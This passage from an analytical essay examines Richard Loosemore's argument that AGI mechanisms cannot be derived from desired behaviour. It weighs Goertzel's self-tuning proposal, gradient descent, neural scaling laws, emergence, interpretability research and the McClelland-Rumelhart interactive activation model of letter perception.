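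Loosemore sometimes treated this step as settled because Goertzel, who was building an AGI himself, agreed that complexity was a major issue. But in the remark quoted in *Reducing AGI complexity*, Goertzel meant complexity in the sense typical of dynamical systems theory. A researcher can expect trouble from feedback and instability without believing that no derivation exists.

A blogger who reviewed the 2007 chapter in March 2008 accepted that intelligence involves complexity but drew a different lesson from it. The blogger's example was a planning program, which has to search through a great many possibilities to find the best plan. Nobody can foresee the result from the program's rules, which is why people need the program. This unpredictability arises *because* the designer took a logical approach, stating precisely what counts as a good plan and having a machine look for it, so it is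 hardly a reason to give up that approach.

The blogger conceded to Loosemore that on hard problems a program must save time by ignoring possibilities that might be good, and that such approximations often do not follow from the statement of the problem. An AGI would need them everywhere. The blogger therefore kept the logical approach for stating problems and for narrow applications, and accepted experiment for the difficult problems in between.

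A less patient commenter said computer scientists had known since Turing that there is no general way to predict what a program will do from its description. Programmers could occasionally prove a subroutine correct but never a whole system, and they still wrote software that worked. The commenter saw no reason why AI programs should be different. The blogger replied that computer scientists routinely prove things about algorithms, such as how large their errors can be and how fast they converge. The two agreed that any real software also needs extensive testing.

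The commenter's argument is strong because the general result concerns *arbitrary* programs, which nobody has to write. Programmers choose from the small minority of programs they can understand, and they divide large programs into pieces to keep them understandable.

Loosemore replied to the blogger that his claim was an empirical one about mechanisms. People who study complex systems find that the low-level parts of those systems tend to be "tangled and nonlinear", he wrote, and proposals for intelligent systems contain parts of the same kind. He did not infer complexity from the difficulty of planning or from any theorem about what computers can calculate, and he did not want to defend such an inference. If he did, a critic could reply that planning programs were improving every year and that he was merely pessimistic.

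Loosemore admitted that the common features were very hard to define and that no fixed set of them always produced complexity. This is more careful than his statement on the blog that four properties "are enough". It also means that the commenter's point still stands. If tangled parts often but not always produce complexity, designers can look for the exceptions, and Loosemore would have to show that none of them could be generally intelligent.

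### The one per cent that makes no sense

Loosemore invented an example to show why a designer's sensible-looking mechanisms might not produce sensible behaviour in a complex mind. In it, evolution has built nervous systems from "concept-builder" units, which constantly compete with one another. Most are inactive at any moment. Some create new units, and some lock onto a small cluster of others and respond only to what that cluster is doing.

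To an observer, much of this would look orderly. Individual units would seem to represent concepts such as *chair*, *upside-down* and *desperation*, and new units would often seem to form by combining two existing concepts. An engineer might build a cleaner version, giving each unit a precise meaning and each combination a precise rule, and leaving out the competition as biological noise. But the original system was intelligent *because* of the competition. Loosemore compared it to an ecology, in which species stay in balance without cooperating to do so. Without some of the untidy mechanisms, the system's intelligence would "drop like a stone".

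Loosemore thought 99% of the system might be understandable, with the other 1% made up of mechanisms that seemed to serve no purpose. In his reply to the blogger, he described these mechanisms as a kind of glue. They might maintain a few quantities that mean nothing at the level of concepts. No designer could have deduced that the mechanisms were needed or explained afterwards why they worked.

He saw three choices for someone who wants to build such a system:

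- Build the tidy version and hope it works. If the situation is as he described, it never will.
- Build the tidy version, then look for the missing 1%. Since the mechanisms bear no relation to what they do for the system, the builder has to search a catalogue of all possible mechanisms. There may also be nothing in the catalogue that would bring *this* tidy version up to the natural one.
- Stay as close as possible to the human cognitive system, because evolution has already done the search, and close the remaining gap by adjusting parameters.

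Loosemore placed many AI researchers in the first group and Goertzel, whom he considered more enlightened, in the second. He recommended the third choice. *Reducing AGI complexity* shows how easily readers could miss his point. It reproduces the network example, then recommends the tidy version, which copies only the brain's high-level patterns and puts a more understandable low-level design underneath.

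Loosemore offered the example only as an illustration, and it shows that such a system is conceivable, not that it is likely. His evidence that it is likely was the general record of complex systems, which he used in 2006 to criticise Bayesian designs. Their designers wanted a machine whose overall reasoning was Bayesian, and they proposed to build it from Bayesian local mechanisms. In complex systems, he wrote, global behaviour tends to look very different from the local mechanisms, so a machine with the same character at both levels would be an "utter freak". He compared the attempt to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where a small patch fits well but the pattern fails as the floor gets bigger.

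In the same collection, however, Loosemore reported that systems with very different local rules often show the same patterns of global behaviour. If intelligence is one of those patterns, many sets of mechanisms could produce it, and some might be tidy. He would need a reason to think that intelligence depends on rare mechanisms when other global patterns do not.

Loosemore's insistence that mechanisms have no relationship at all to their effects is also hard to reconcile with evolution. If he were right, evolution would have had to find the missing 1% by luck. But evolution works by keeping variants that do slightly better than their rivals, so there must have been a path of small improvements. Loosemore could reply that this path began with untidy systems and that no such path begins with a tidy one. That reply is consistent, but it implies that mechanisms do have some relationship to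 their effects, and that the engineer's mistake was to start with the wrong kind of system.

His estimate of the effort the search would take was loose as well. He said the builder might need a computer the size of a planet and as much time as evolution took, and that even a billionth of that effort "would still take forever". Nervous systems have existed for more than 500 million years, and a billionth of that is about six months, so the obstacle would be the size of the computer rather than the time.

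The third choice has a more serious problem. Anyone who copies the human system imperfectly will make small omissions, which Loosemore proposes to repair by tuning, but in the example small omissions are disastrous and tuning cannot repair them. He did say this would work only if the copy was close enough. John Rose, discussing the example with him on the list, replied that a monkey's brain is already close. Nobody knows how close is enough, or which details of human cognition a copy has to include. Human brains vary a good deal and, as Porter remarked, most babies turn out roughly as expected. That suggests a mind can tolerate many small differences, which makes imperfect copies more promising but weakens the case that a tidy design must fail.

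### Hard to design or impossible to build

Loosemore did not conclude from this that AGI is impossible. At the end of the 2006 collection he asked whether he was claiming that, and answered "NO!". Landgrebe and Smith start from a similar point in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* but conclude that AGI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer.

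The similarity is limited, because Loosemore's disconnect is about deriving a system's behavior from its rules. If the parts of a mind follow rules that somebody can write down, a computer can run those rules, as it runs the Game of Life, even if nobody can predict the result. Landgrebe and Smith therefore also need to claim that nobody can write down adequate rules for the brain, or that a computer could not follow them.

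The philosopher William Rapaport reconstructs their argument in four steps: AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the brain; the brain is a complex system; the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software; and it is mathematically impossible to model or analyse complex systems predictively. He replies that they have shown at most that the task is impossible in practice with present mathematics, which is a much weaker claim than that it is impossible in principle. He also doubts that an AGI would need a perfect model of the brain.

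The second and more relevant reply is that an exact emulation of a particular brain would have to behave as that brain does, whereas an AGI only has to be intelligent. Loosemore could accept this, although his recommendation to stay close to human cognition brings him nearer to emulation than his optimism suggests. He wanted to copy how thought is organised, such as how concepts form and interact, but not every neuron.

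### Theoretical psychology

Loosemore wanted researchers to find out by experiment what they cannot derive, an approach he calls "theoretical psychology" in the 2007 abstract. They would propose local mechanisms of intelligence, build systems that use them and measure how the mechanisms relate to performance. They would test many variants systematically instead of spending years on one design chosen because it seemed reasonable.

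In an October 2005 proposal, which Wilson quoted, he said that someone who was not an expert programmer should be able to produce 100 designs for a cognitive system, each with different local mechanisms. The researcher would give all 100 the same data from an environment, analyse what happened inside them and compare their behaviour. This would take a week, and the next week there would be 100 more. He said no existing development software made this easy.

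The *Manifesto* extends the plan to the study of human cognition, where the model that best fits the data on memory may be incompatible with the best model of language. Loosemore proposed "generators" that take parameters and produce large sets of models. Each generator would belong to a framework, a prototype theory of the whole mind, and the models would constrain one another until a compatible set emerged. His own framework was a generalised form of connectionism, which explains thought by the interaction of many simple units. He again thought the plan required a new class of software tools.

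Wilson doubted that anybody could invent designs that fast. To produce 100 in a week, he argued, a researcher would have to write very simple specifications or make the designs very similar. The search would then be either too coarse or too slow for such a large space. The plan might work if researchers already had all the essential modules and only needed to find the right connections, but specifying the modules would be the hard part. He also denied that the method was new, since Douglas Lenat had tried hundreds of hand-written rules of thumb and many structural features in Eurisko, a program that also modified itself.

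A simple calculation supports Wilson's concern about size. A laboratory that tests 100 designs a week could try all 1,024 combinations of ten two-way choices in under 11 weeks, but it would need about 200 years to try the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 such choices. Experimenters in other fields avoid this problem by testing a well-chosen sample. They can estimate the separate effects of 20 two-way choices from as few as 24 trials, provided the choices do not interact much. But Loosemore expected them to interact strongly. Theoretical psychology can succeed only if similar designs tend to behave similarly, so that researchers can use each week's results to choose the next week's designs. The more literally one takes Loosemore's statement that mechanisms have no relation to their effects, the less researchers can learn from his method.

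Loosemore's complaint that narrow AI systems are mollycoddled also applies to his own plan. He held that complexity becomes apparent when a system runs for a long time in a general environment and learns its own concepts. A design tested for only part of a week, on prepared data, would be as sheltered as those narrow systems. Wilson noted that past attempts at a complete AGI had taken years or decades, and that nobody had finished one. Short trials could still usefully eliminate designs that fail early, but they could not show that the remaining designs would keep working.

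Loosemore defended the method by claiming in his abstract that something similar had been tried a few times and had quickly produced impressive results. He was probably thinking of the connectionist research of the 1980s, which strongly influenced the *Manifesto*. These few successes suggest that the approach can be productive, but they came from models of particular abilities, so they provide little evidence that it would work for whole minds.

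Other researchers wanted a change of method without relying on Loosemore's premises. The AI researcher Thórisson describes the mind as a large, densely coupled system of many *different* parts. Because these parts rarely duplicate one another's functions, he argues, explaining the whole requires understanding every part. Loosemore's complex systems consist of many roughly identical elements, so the two men give different reasons for the difficulty. Thórisson adds that his arguments about how to develop AI largely do not depend on what kind of system the mind is, so most of the objections to Loosemore's third step do not apply to them.

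*Reframing Cognitive Science as a Complexity Science* offers a more hopeful view of complexity in psychology. It treats emergence, nonlinearity and self-organisation as quantities that can be used to understand natural minds with mathematical rigour. If that is right, complexity need not prevent explanation. But the explanation might still not enable anyone to design a mind, since describing an existing pattern is easier than finding mechanisms that would produce a new one.

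### Risk, slow progress and the missing evidence

Loosemore said he had no proof. He asked how likely it was that intelligent systems are complex, and what would happen if researchers ignored the problem and it turned out to be real. He concluded that the risks were high enough to assume the worst.

An argument about risk does not need proof, but each uncertain step makes it less likely that the whole argument holds. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to each of three claims, assuming the earlier ones are true: that the important behaviour of a system with tangled parts cannot be derived, that an AGI needs such parts, and that the necessary mechanisms will look unrelated to their effects. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which is still a serious risk for anyone planning to devote a career to one design.

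Whether the risk justifies a change of method depends on the alternative. Let $p$ be the probability that the complex systems problem is real, and suppose that conventional design then always fails. Let $s$ be its chance of success if the problem is not real, and $e$ the chance that theoretical psychology succeeds overall. Changing method improves the odds only if

$$e > (1-p)\,s.$$

If $p$ is 50% and $s$ is 40%, theoretical psychology needs a better than 20% chance of success. Loosemore argued at length that $p$ is high but offered little evidence about $e$. A field can also divide its efforts, so even a high $p$ is a reason for some researchers to change method, but not all of them.

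Loosemore thought the history of AI supported his argument. If the complex systems problem were real and researchers ignored it, they would start new approaches, get stuck and abandon them. They would make progress in particular areas without joining the pieces together, and they would conclude each time that building AI was merely harder than they had thought. He said this was exactly what had happened in the previous 50 years.

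Other explanations predict much the same history of slow progress. Computers may have been too slow, data may have been too scarce, or intelligence may require many separate discoveries. Suppose 50 slow years were 95% likely if the complex systems problem was the cause and 80% likely under the other explanations. Someone who began with 30% confidence in the complex systems explanation should then raise it only to about 34%. The record Loosemore cites also stops around 2008. AI has advanced much faster since then, largely because researchers trained networks instead of writing out their mechanisms, so the later record counts against him only if training is a form of the design he criticised.

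He also wrote that complexity would never show up as a specific fault. *Reducing AGI complexity* quotes his description of a system that looks as if it ought to work but, once it runs on its own, "gradually drifts into imbecility" for no clear reason. Researchers could always blame a lack of effort, so they would never find clear evidence of the real cause. He told the AGI list that nobody could ever determine the exact risk and that researchers would have to decide blind. These claims fit awkwardly with the appeal to history, because they imply that 50 years of failure are not clear evidence either.

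The claim is easier to refute than to confirm. Loosemore would be wrong about design if a team derived an AGI's mechanisms from a specification of its behaviour, built it and found that it worked as expected. He in effect challenged the Bayesians to do this. An AGI found by trial and error would not refute him, because he thought people would have to find one that way.

Researchers could also test parts of the argument without finishing an AGI. They could build a family of learning systems, increase memory, development, identity and nonlinearity one at a time, and record when their predictions of the overall behaviour begin to fail. That would supply the threshold Porter asked for. To test the example of the concept-builders, they could remove the mechanisms that nobody can explain from a capable system and see whether its abilities collapse or decline only a little. They could also run sheltered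 systems for longer and in more varied surroundings, and check whether engineers can trace the cause of any deterioration. If they always could, that would count against Loosemore. Repeated decline with no traceable fault would support him, though a critic could still say that the engineers had not looked hard enough. Loosemore wanted theoretical psychology to study how mechanisms relate to performance, as these experiments would.

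## Whether tuning, search or training gets round the problem

Loosemore's argument is about what designers can derive, but they may not need to derive a mind's mechanisms if some procedure can find them. The machine might adjust itself as it runs, or its builders might search or train for the right mechanisms beforehand. Goertzel proposed self-adjustment on the AGI list, and Loosemore answered him. Training is a harder case for Loosemore because it has since produced far more capable systems than anyone on the list had.

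### Goertzel's self-tuning machine

Goertzel accepted that minds are complex. In *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), he asked whether complexity science could model something as complex as the mind, answered with "a guarded yes" and presented his own model. On the list, he also agreed with Loosemore that it would probably be intractable for people to tune from outside all of an AGI's parameters, the numbers a design leaves open.

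Loosemore complained that Goertzel had offered only intuition for thinking the danger small. In a message that another subscriber, James Ratcliff, quoted in full, Goertzel replied that Loosemore's argument depended on intuition too. His reason for thinking the danger small was that a properly built AGI would tune its own parameters. He recognized that if one component tunes another and both are complex, something has to tune the tuner, so he proposed that each component needs a tuner slightly less complex than itself.

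Such a chain does come to an end. Suppose the first component has a million parameters and each tuner has half as many as the component it tunes. The 20th tuner has about one parameter, which a person can set by hand, and all the tuners together have only about a million. If each tuner is just 10% smaller than the component it tunes, the chain needs about 130 tuners, with some nine million parameters between them. But this arithmetic does not show that a simpler component can tune a more complex one. Goertzel admitted that this is not possible in every system, that he had not defined complexity and that his argument was only conceptual. He also said that Novamente, the AGI his team was designing, was not explicitly built as such a chain, though it relied on similar logic in many places.

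Loosemore answered by asking readers to imagine an AGI that stores a truth value with each statement, such as 0.9 for "I like cats". Suppose the machinery that updates these values stops working once the system grows large. Suppose also that the only designs that work store no truth values, and that an outside operation calculates each one from a cluster of connected symbols. However well the first system tunes itself, it will never discard its truth values and rebuild itself using one of those designs.

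Ratcliff sided with Goertzel and thought the two systems were more alike than they looked. The 0.9 would be a temporary result, calculated from other facts, such as the speaker's fondness for a cat called Rosemary. Either system would have to revise it on learning that the speaker disliked another cat. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it does not refute Loosemore's general point, because tuning adjusts the settings a designer has provided and does not change which ones the designer chose to provide.

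Engineers can change an early design choice themselves, as Porter pointed out in December 2007. He expected some of these choices to be wrong and to require significant software revisions, as is common with a new kind of system. He wanted researchers to start building at once, on machines costing up to about $100,000, and see what worked. Loosemore feared that an early commitment, such as storing truth values, could rule out every workable design while the builders kept adjusting parameters.

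### What controls the reasoning in Novamente

Loosemore had a more specific complaint about Novamente and similar systems. Their designers make sure that each inference from true premises leads to a true conclusion. But he thought the whole system's intelligence depended on other structures that determine which inferences it makes and how far it pursues them.

A small calculation shows why he worried. If 100 valid inferences are available at every step, there are $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, chains of reasoning ten steps long. Nearly all of these chains are useless, even though they are valid. A proof that the rules of inference are sound doesn't help identify the useful ones.

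A small demonstration can hide this. In his September 2005 post, Loosemore wrote that a system might run comfortably on a few well-structured pieces of knowledge set up by the programmer, until it "gradually seizes up". Twenty facts make only 190 pairs, so almost any method of choosing among them will work, but 100,000 facts make about five billion.

Another subscriber, who had read the detailed Novamente design, also wanted knowledge to work the same way at every scale and thought the team should have built this in earlier. But he believed that someone could build an AGI on Novamente, and that moderate changes would address Loosemore's complaints. Loosemore disagreed. He thought the scale problem was a symptom of a deeper one, which the team could not solve by assigning a PhD to each difficulty separately.

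He was right that proofs about single inferences do not establish how a large system will behave. But developers can train the part that controls the system instead of programming it by hand. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Programmers wrote the search procedure and the rules of the game, which guarantee that each move is legal, while trained networks selected which legal moves to examine more closely. Go suits this method because every game has a winner, which provides a measurable result for training.

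### How training finds a mechanism

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into training a neural network. There is an architecture, which is a chain of simple mathematical operations containing many adjustable parameters. There is a set of data, a measure of error called the loss, and a rule for changing the parameters. In its basic form the rule is

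$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla L\big(\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is the list of all the parameters after $t$ steps and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Because of the minus sign, each parameter moves in the direction that reduces the loss. Repeating this step is called gradient descent.

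Suppose a network has two parameters and multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. Its builder wants an output of 6 when the input is 1, and the loss is the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs. At the starting values of $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is $2 \times (2 - 6) \times b = -16$ for $a$ and $2 \times (2 - 6) \times a = -8$ for $b$. With a learning rate of 0.05, $a$ rises by 0.8 to 1.8 and $b$ by 0.4 to 2.4. The output is now 4.32 and the loss about 2.8. One more step gives $a \approx 2.20$ and $b \approx 2.70$, with an output of about 5.95 and a loss of about 0.002.

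The builder did not have to know that 2.2 and 2.7 would work, or decide what each number should contribute. Other pairs, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, would have worked equally well. In his example of the concept-builders, Loosemore assumed that working mechanisms are rare. Where they are plentiful, a procedure that finds a nearby one is enough.

Real networks can have billions of parameters, and testing a small change in each one separately would take billions of runs for a single step. Backpropagation avoids this by working backwards from the error, multiplying together the slopes of successive operations. It computes the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few runs, however many parameters there are.

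This changes the inverse question that Loosemore asked about Conway. Conway would have had to get from a desired pattern to a rule in one step, with no way of telling that a wrong rule was nearly right. A rule of Life is also a table of yes-or-no entries, so he could not have adjusted it gradually. Gradient descent uses a very limited mathematical link between parts and whole. The gradient describes only how small changes to the network's current parameters would affect a single global quantity, the loss, and it is recalculated after each step. Loosemore may be right that no compact relation connects a mind's mechanisms with its behaviour, but gradient descent can work without one.

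Gradient descent also supports Goertzel, although he thought a tuner had to be almost as complex as the thing it tuned, and gradient descent tunes billions of parameters with a one-line rule. People still choose a few settings, such as the learning rate, but Simon and colleagues report that engineers can now carry many of these over from small networks to large ones.

Loosemore's reply about truth values is weaker against training than against tuning. A network's designer chooses its low-level arithmetic but not how it will represent a belief. If training leads the network to represent a belief as a pattern across many units, which an outsider has to calculate, the result is close to the second of Loosemore's imagined systems, reached without anyone redesigning the network.

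### When the error gives no direction

The method depends on a useful slope. If a program scores 1 for a completely correct proof and 0 for anything else, nearly every small change to a bad program leaves the score at 0, so the gradient is zero. Long chains of operations can also make the slope very small or very large. If each step multiplies the effect of a change by 0.9, only about 1/38,000 of the effect remains after 100 steps, while a factor of 1.1 increases it almost 14,000-fold. In the chaotic doubling process, where the factor is 2, the slope after 30 steps is about a billion, so it is a reliable guide only for changes smaller than about a billionth.

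This matters for Loosemore's case because he was thinking of a machine that interacts with itself and its surroundings for a lifetime, and nobody could expect a clean gradient across that whole history. Engineers have to choose architectures that keep signals within bounds, for example by scaling down what each layer of a very deep network contributes. So they are still designing, but for trainability rather than for a particular thought process.

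Where there is no slope to follow, a builder can use search. A genetic algorithm makes many variants of a program, keeps those that score best and varies them again. It can change a program's structure as well as its settings, so in principle it could replace one of Loosemore's imagined designs with the other. Novamente included such a tool, called MOSES. Porter observed that genetic algorithms had succeeded mainly where the builder had a clear, measurable standard of fitness, and that the high-level behaviour of an AGI in a complicated environment often has no such standard. He also didn't know what would happen when many systems under genetic control interacted. He preferred systems that assemble new ideas from recorded experience, which he thought would be more stable.

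Builders of language models get round the lack of a standard for general intelligence by using a narrower one. In training, a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge quantity of text. Its loss is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability. The text supplies the correct answers, so people do not have to grade the model's general behaviour. But training reduces the loss that the builders measure, even if they care about something else, and a model with a low loss can still produce fluent falsehoods or have bad values.

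The measure also covers only the examples in the data. If the training examples pair 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, the rules $y = x$ and $y = x^2$ both fit, so the loss is zero for each and there is no slope towards either. But at $x = 10$ the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 100. More examples would separate these two rules, but other rules would fit the new examples too and still differ elsewhere. This is a more exact form of Loosemore's complaint about sheltered systems. Training on more varied data reduces the problem but does not remove it.

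### Scaling laws

Given how little anyone understands about the inside of a large network, one might expect its overall performance to be erratic. In fact the loss follows a smooth curve. For a given family of architectures, it falls as a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of parameters. If data is the limiting factor, the relation has the form

$$L(P) - L_\infty \propto P^{-\alpha},$$

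where $P$ is the number of training tokens and $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of data would remove. With an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.15, chosen here for illustration, ten times as much data cuts the removable error by about 29%, and it takes about 100 times as much to halve it.

Researchers found these laws by training networks of different sizes and plotting the results. Simon and colleagues write that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. The power law is a global regularity that emerges from billions of interacting parts, and people discovered it by experiment, as Loosemore said they would have to. Engineers have nevertheless used it to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. As with the gas law, they can plan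 for the whole system without knowing what any one part will do.

Theorists have also begun to derive parts of it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, claim the first theory that predicts the exponent for modern language models trained on natural text, for the case where data is the limit. They start from the fact that tokens far apart in a text are only weakly related. The correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about $P^{-1/2}$. Setting the two equal shows how far back a model can usefully look:

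$$n^{*} \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining removable uncertainty falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. Putting $n^{*}$ into this expression gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ were 1, for example, 100 times as much data would let a model use a context ten times as long. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the exponent would then be 0.15.

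Cagnetta and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on machine-written children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the results agreed very well with their predictions. Their derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, so the exponent depends on the network as well as the text. They also had to estimate $\gamma$ from the errors of trained models, because counting every possible context would take far too much text. The estimates were consistent across three kinds of network, which makes it more likely that $\gamma$ is a property of the language, but one of the theory's inputs still has to come from experiments with networks.

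*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency falls in a regular way with its rank. Under stated assumptions, this leads to a power law for the growth of vocabulary, then to one for the growth of information with text length, and finally to neural scaling. The paper leaves open why the information in natural language grows this way.

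In another case, theorists have explained more of what experiments found. Researchers measured the "sharpness" of the loss during training, meaning how quickly its slope changes in the most curved direction. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent overshoots by more each time if the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, that limit is 20. If the sharpness is 25, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - 0.1 \times 25 = -1.5$, so a parameter 1 unit away jumps to 1.5 units away on the other side, and then to 2.25 units away on the original side. Experimenters found in 2021 that the sharpness of typical networks climbs to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. The following year, theorists showed how the oscillations themselves push the network towards flatter regions. Nobody has fully explained the initial climb in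 realistic networks, but these results count against Loosemore's strong claim that no derivation exists for the regularities of complex systems, because people have derived some of them after finding them by experiment.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers can't tell from a smooth loss curve which tasks a model can do. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) discusses a much-cited test of three-digit addition. A model with six billion parameters scored 1% and one with 13 billion scored 8%, but one with 175 billion scored 80%. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called abilities like this "emergent" because nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

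Later researchers showed that some of these jumps disappear under a more gradual measure of success. Suppose an answer has three digits, a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability, and an answer counts only if all three are right. Digit accuracies of 20%, 43% and 93% then produce scores of about 1%, 8% and 80%. Digit accuracy more than doubles from each model to the next, but the score rises by about 7 percentage points the first time and 72 the second. The third model is also 13 times the size of the second, so these figures alone cannot show how abrupt the change was. Other studies have questioned whether every sudden jump disappears in this way. Another proposed explanation is that larger models simply become better at learning from examples in the prompt and, after further training, at following instructions.

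The practical issue for Loosemore's argument is whether engineers can foresee an ability before they build the model that has it. A measure on which progress was smooth helps them extrapolate to the next model only if they can choose that measure in advance. Otherwise, they have to build the model and test it.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a property isn't emergent just because it is surprising or appears abruptly. In complexity science, they argue, a property is emergent when it allows a new and shorter description that still predicts the system's behaviour without the microscopic details, as fluid dynamics predicts how a liquid flows without tracking its molecules. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to understand. A sudden jump in a test score is therefore poor evidence for a global-local disconnect, but a failure to find any such description would count as evidence.

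### Trained networks as evidence in 2026

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues took it for granted that properly trained networks perform a wide array of tasks at a superhuman level. In the same passage they wrote that people still train networks by methods found "largely through trial and error", and that theory has little part in daily practice. The progress came from a largely experimental field. Loosemore had asked researchers to experiment, and had predicted that AI would go in circles if they kept to designs derived from theory.

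In the December 2007 exchange with Porter, he distinguished the mechanisms that a system builds for itself as it learns from those its designers choose, and said that designers had to generate and test their own choices while the system learned. Developers now do something similar when they train a network and also compare architectures, data and training methods. Their method differs from his "theoretical psychology" mainly in the amount of feedback. He imagined researchers examining 100 designs a week, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a single design at each of a great many steps.

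The same networks count against Loosemore's view that builders should stay as close as they can to human cognition, the only one of his three options that he thought likely to work. Language models do not reproduce the way people form concepts, and their builders chose the components mostly for how well they trained. Loosemore could point out that these models are connectionist, like his own framework, and that they learn from text people wrote, through which they may have inherited some results of evolution's search. But that human contribution is in the data, and a builder can use it without copying the mechanisms of human thought.

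The success of trained networks does little to support the hand-built logical designs that Loosemore attacked, such as an AGI based on explicit truth values. Those designs need someone to specify the system's beliefs and write down its rules of inference, and nobody did that for the trained networks.

The Game of Life, Loosemore's favourite illustration, also looks less apt for systems that learn. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, where simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" emergence, where a system absorbs structure from a complex environment. The Game of Life is of the first kind, and brains and language models are of the second. Much of what is hard to foresee in a language model comes from its data, not from the interaction rules alone, and its developers can influence its behaviour by changing the data, a means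 of control that Conway did not have.

Whether performance on this scale amounts to general intelligence is still open to dispute. Krakauer and colleagues compare language models to a huge collection of calculators, whose abilities may well exceed human ones. They reserve "intelligence" for doing more with less, as when a mathematician explains many phenomena with a few ideas, and in 2025 they considered this unproven for language models. Higher test scores would not settle their doubt, because it concerns how a model reaches its answers.

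### Reading a mechanism after training has found it

Ratcliff insisted that people must be able to ask any AGI for the reasoning behind its decisions, however it stores its knowledge. He found the idea of a system that could not explain itself "very scary". A builder who finds a mechanism by training lacks the explanation that deriving it would have provided, and has to look for one afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find such explanations by tracing how a network's internal parts produce its outputs.

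These researchers have better access to what they study than anyone who studies a brain, because they can record every parameter and internal signal and repeat an experiment exactly. Simon and colleagues therefore say that the obstacle to understanding is complexity rather than opacity.

Near the end of training, a network that sorts images into classes tends to represent all the members of a class in almost the same way. The average representations of the classes end up equally far apart, so that three classes form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. Theorists have since explained this arrangement as the one that minimises the loss under common training conditions. This compact description of a trained mechanism covers only the final stage of processing and does not explain how the earlier layers recognised a cat.

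Results for language models are less encouraging. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in fairly simple contexts. Describing the mechanisms faithfully apparently required an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", a map of which internal features influence which others. This doesn't establish Loosemore's claim that nobody could ever explain why such mechanisms work, because the graph is an explanation, though one too long for anyone to use in full. The evidence so far on trained networks fits the weaker sense of a missing derivation, that it is too long to be practical, better than the sense Loosemore intended.

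Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will help by identifying the right variables, and they say it would relate to interpretability as physics does to biology. For now, an engineer is in much the same position as someone shown a glider in the Game of Life. She can often work out why a mechanism does what it does once she has found it, but she has no list of all the mechanisms in the network, so she cannot rule out one she has not yet seen at work.

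## How a system of weak constraints settles by relaxation

Relaxation makes repeated local adjustments to the states of a network's units until the network better satisfies its constraints. Unlike training, it doesn't change the strengths of the connections. Loosemore wanted an AGI to think by relaxation, and wanted its motives to influence its thinking in the same way, without a separate module that reasons over written goals. The constraints he had in mind are weak, meaning that each favors some combinations of states among two or more units, but other constraints can override it and none determines the outcome alone.

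The idea comes from the connectionist psychology of the 1980s. *Questioning Foundations*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, explains that the connectionists rejected the assumption that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, as a digital computer does. Their networks hold knowledge in the weighted connections between units that work in parallel. In 2014 Loosemore cited a 1986 chapter by James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton for the view that weak constraints describe human cognition best and make an AI flexible, insensitive to noise and less brittle than one based on logic.

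### Reading letters in words

Psychologists had known since the 1880s that people identify briefly flashed letters more accurately in words than in random strings. People might have been seeing most of a word and guessing the rest, but Reicher ruled this out in 1969. He flashed a word, an unpronounceable string or a single letter, covered it with a patterned mask, and asked which of two letters had been in a given position. After WORK, for example, the choice might be between K and D. Both letters complete a word, so knowing English did not help anyone guess. People still identified letters more accurately in words than in strings, or even alone. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because a single letter should be as easy to remember as a letter in a word.

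*An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) tries to explain this result and several others. The advantage persists when capitals and small letters are mixed, so it doesn't depend on the familiar shape of a word. It extends to pronounceable non-words such as MAVE. It is also no greater when the other letters narrow the choice. Under the conditions that produce a large word advantage, people did about equally well with -HIP, which allows only S, C or W at the start, and -INK, which allows at least 12 letters.

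Their model has a node for every four-letter word it knows and a node for every letter in each of the four positions. Nodes that fit together excite each other, as *work* and a final *k* do. Nodes that conflict inhibit each other, so all the word nodes compete. The net input to node $i$ is

$$n_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, e_j - \sum_k \gamma_{ik}\, i_k,$$

where the $e_j$ are the activations of active neighbours that excite it, the $i_k$ are those of active neighbours that inhibit it, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of the connections. When the net input is positive, the activation $a_i$ changes at each step to

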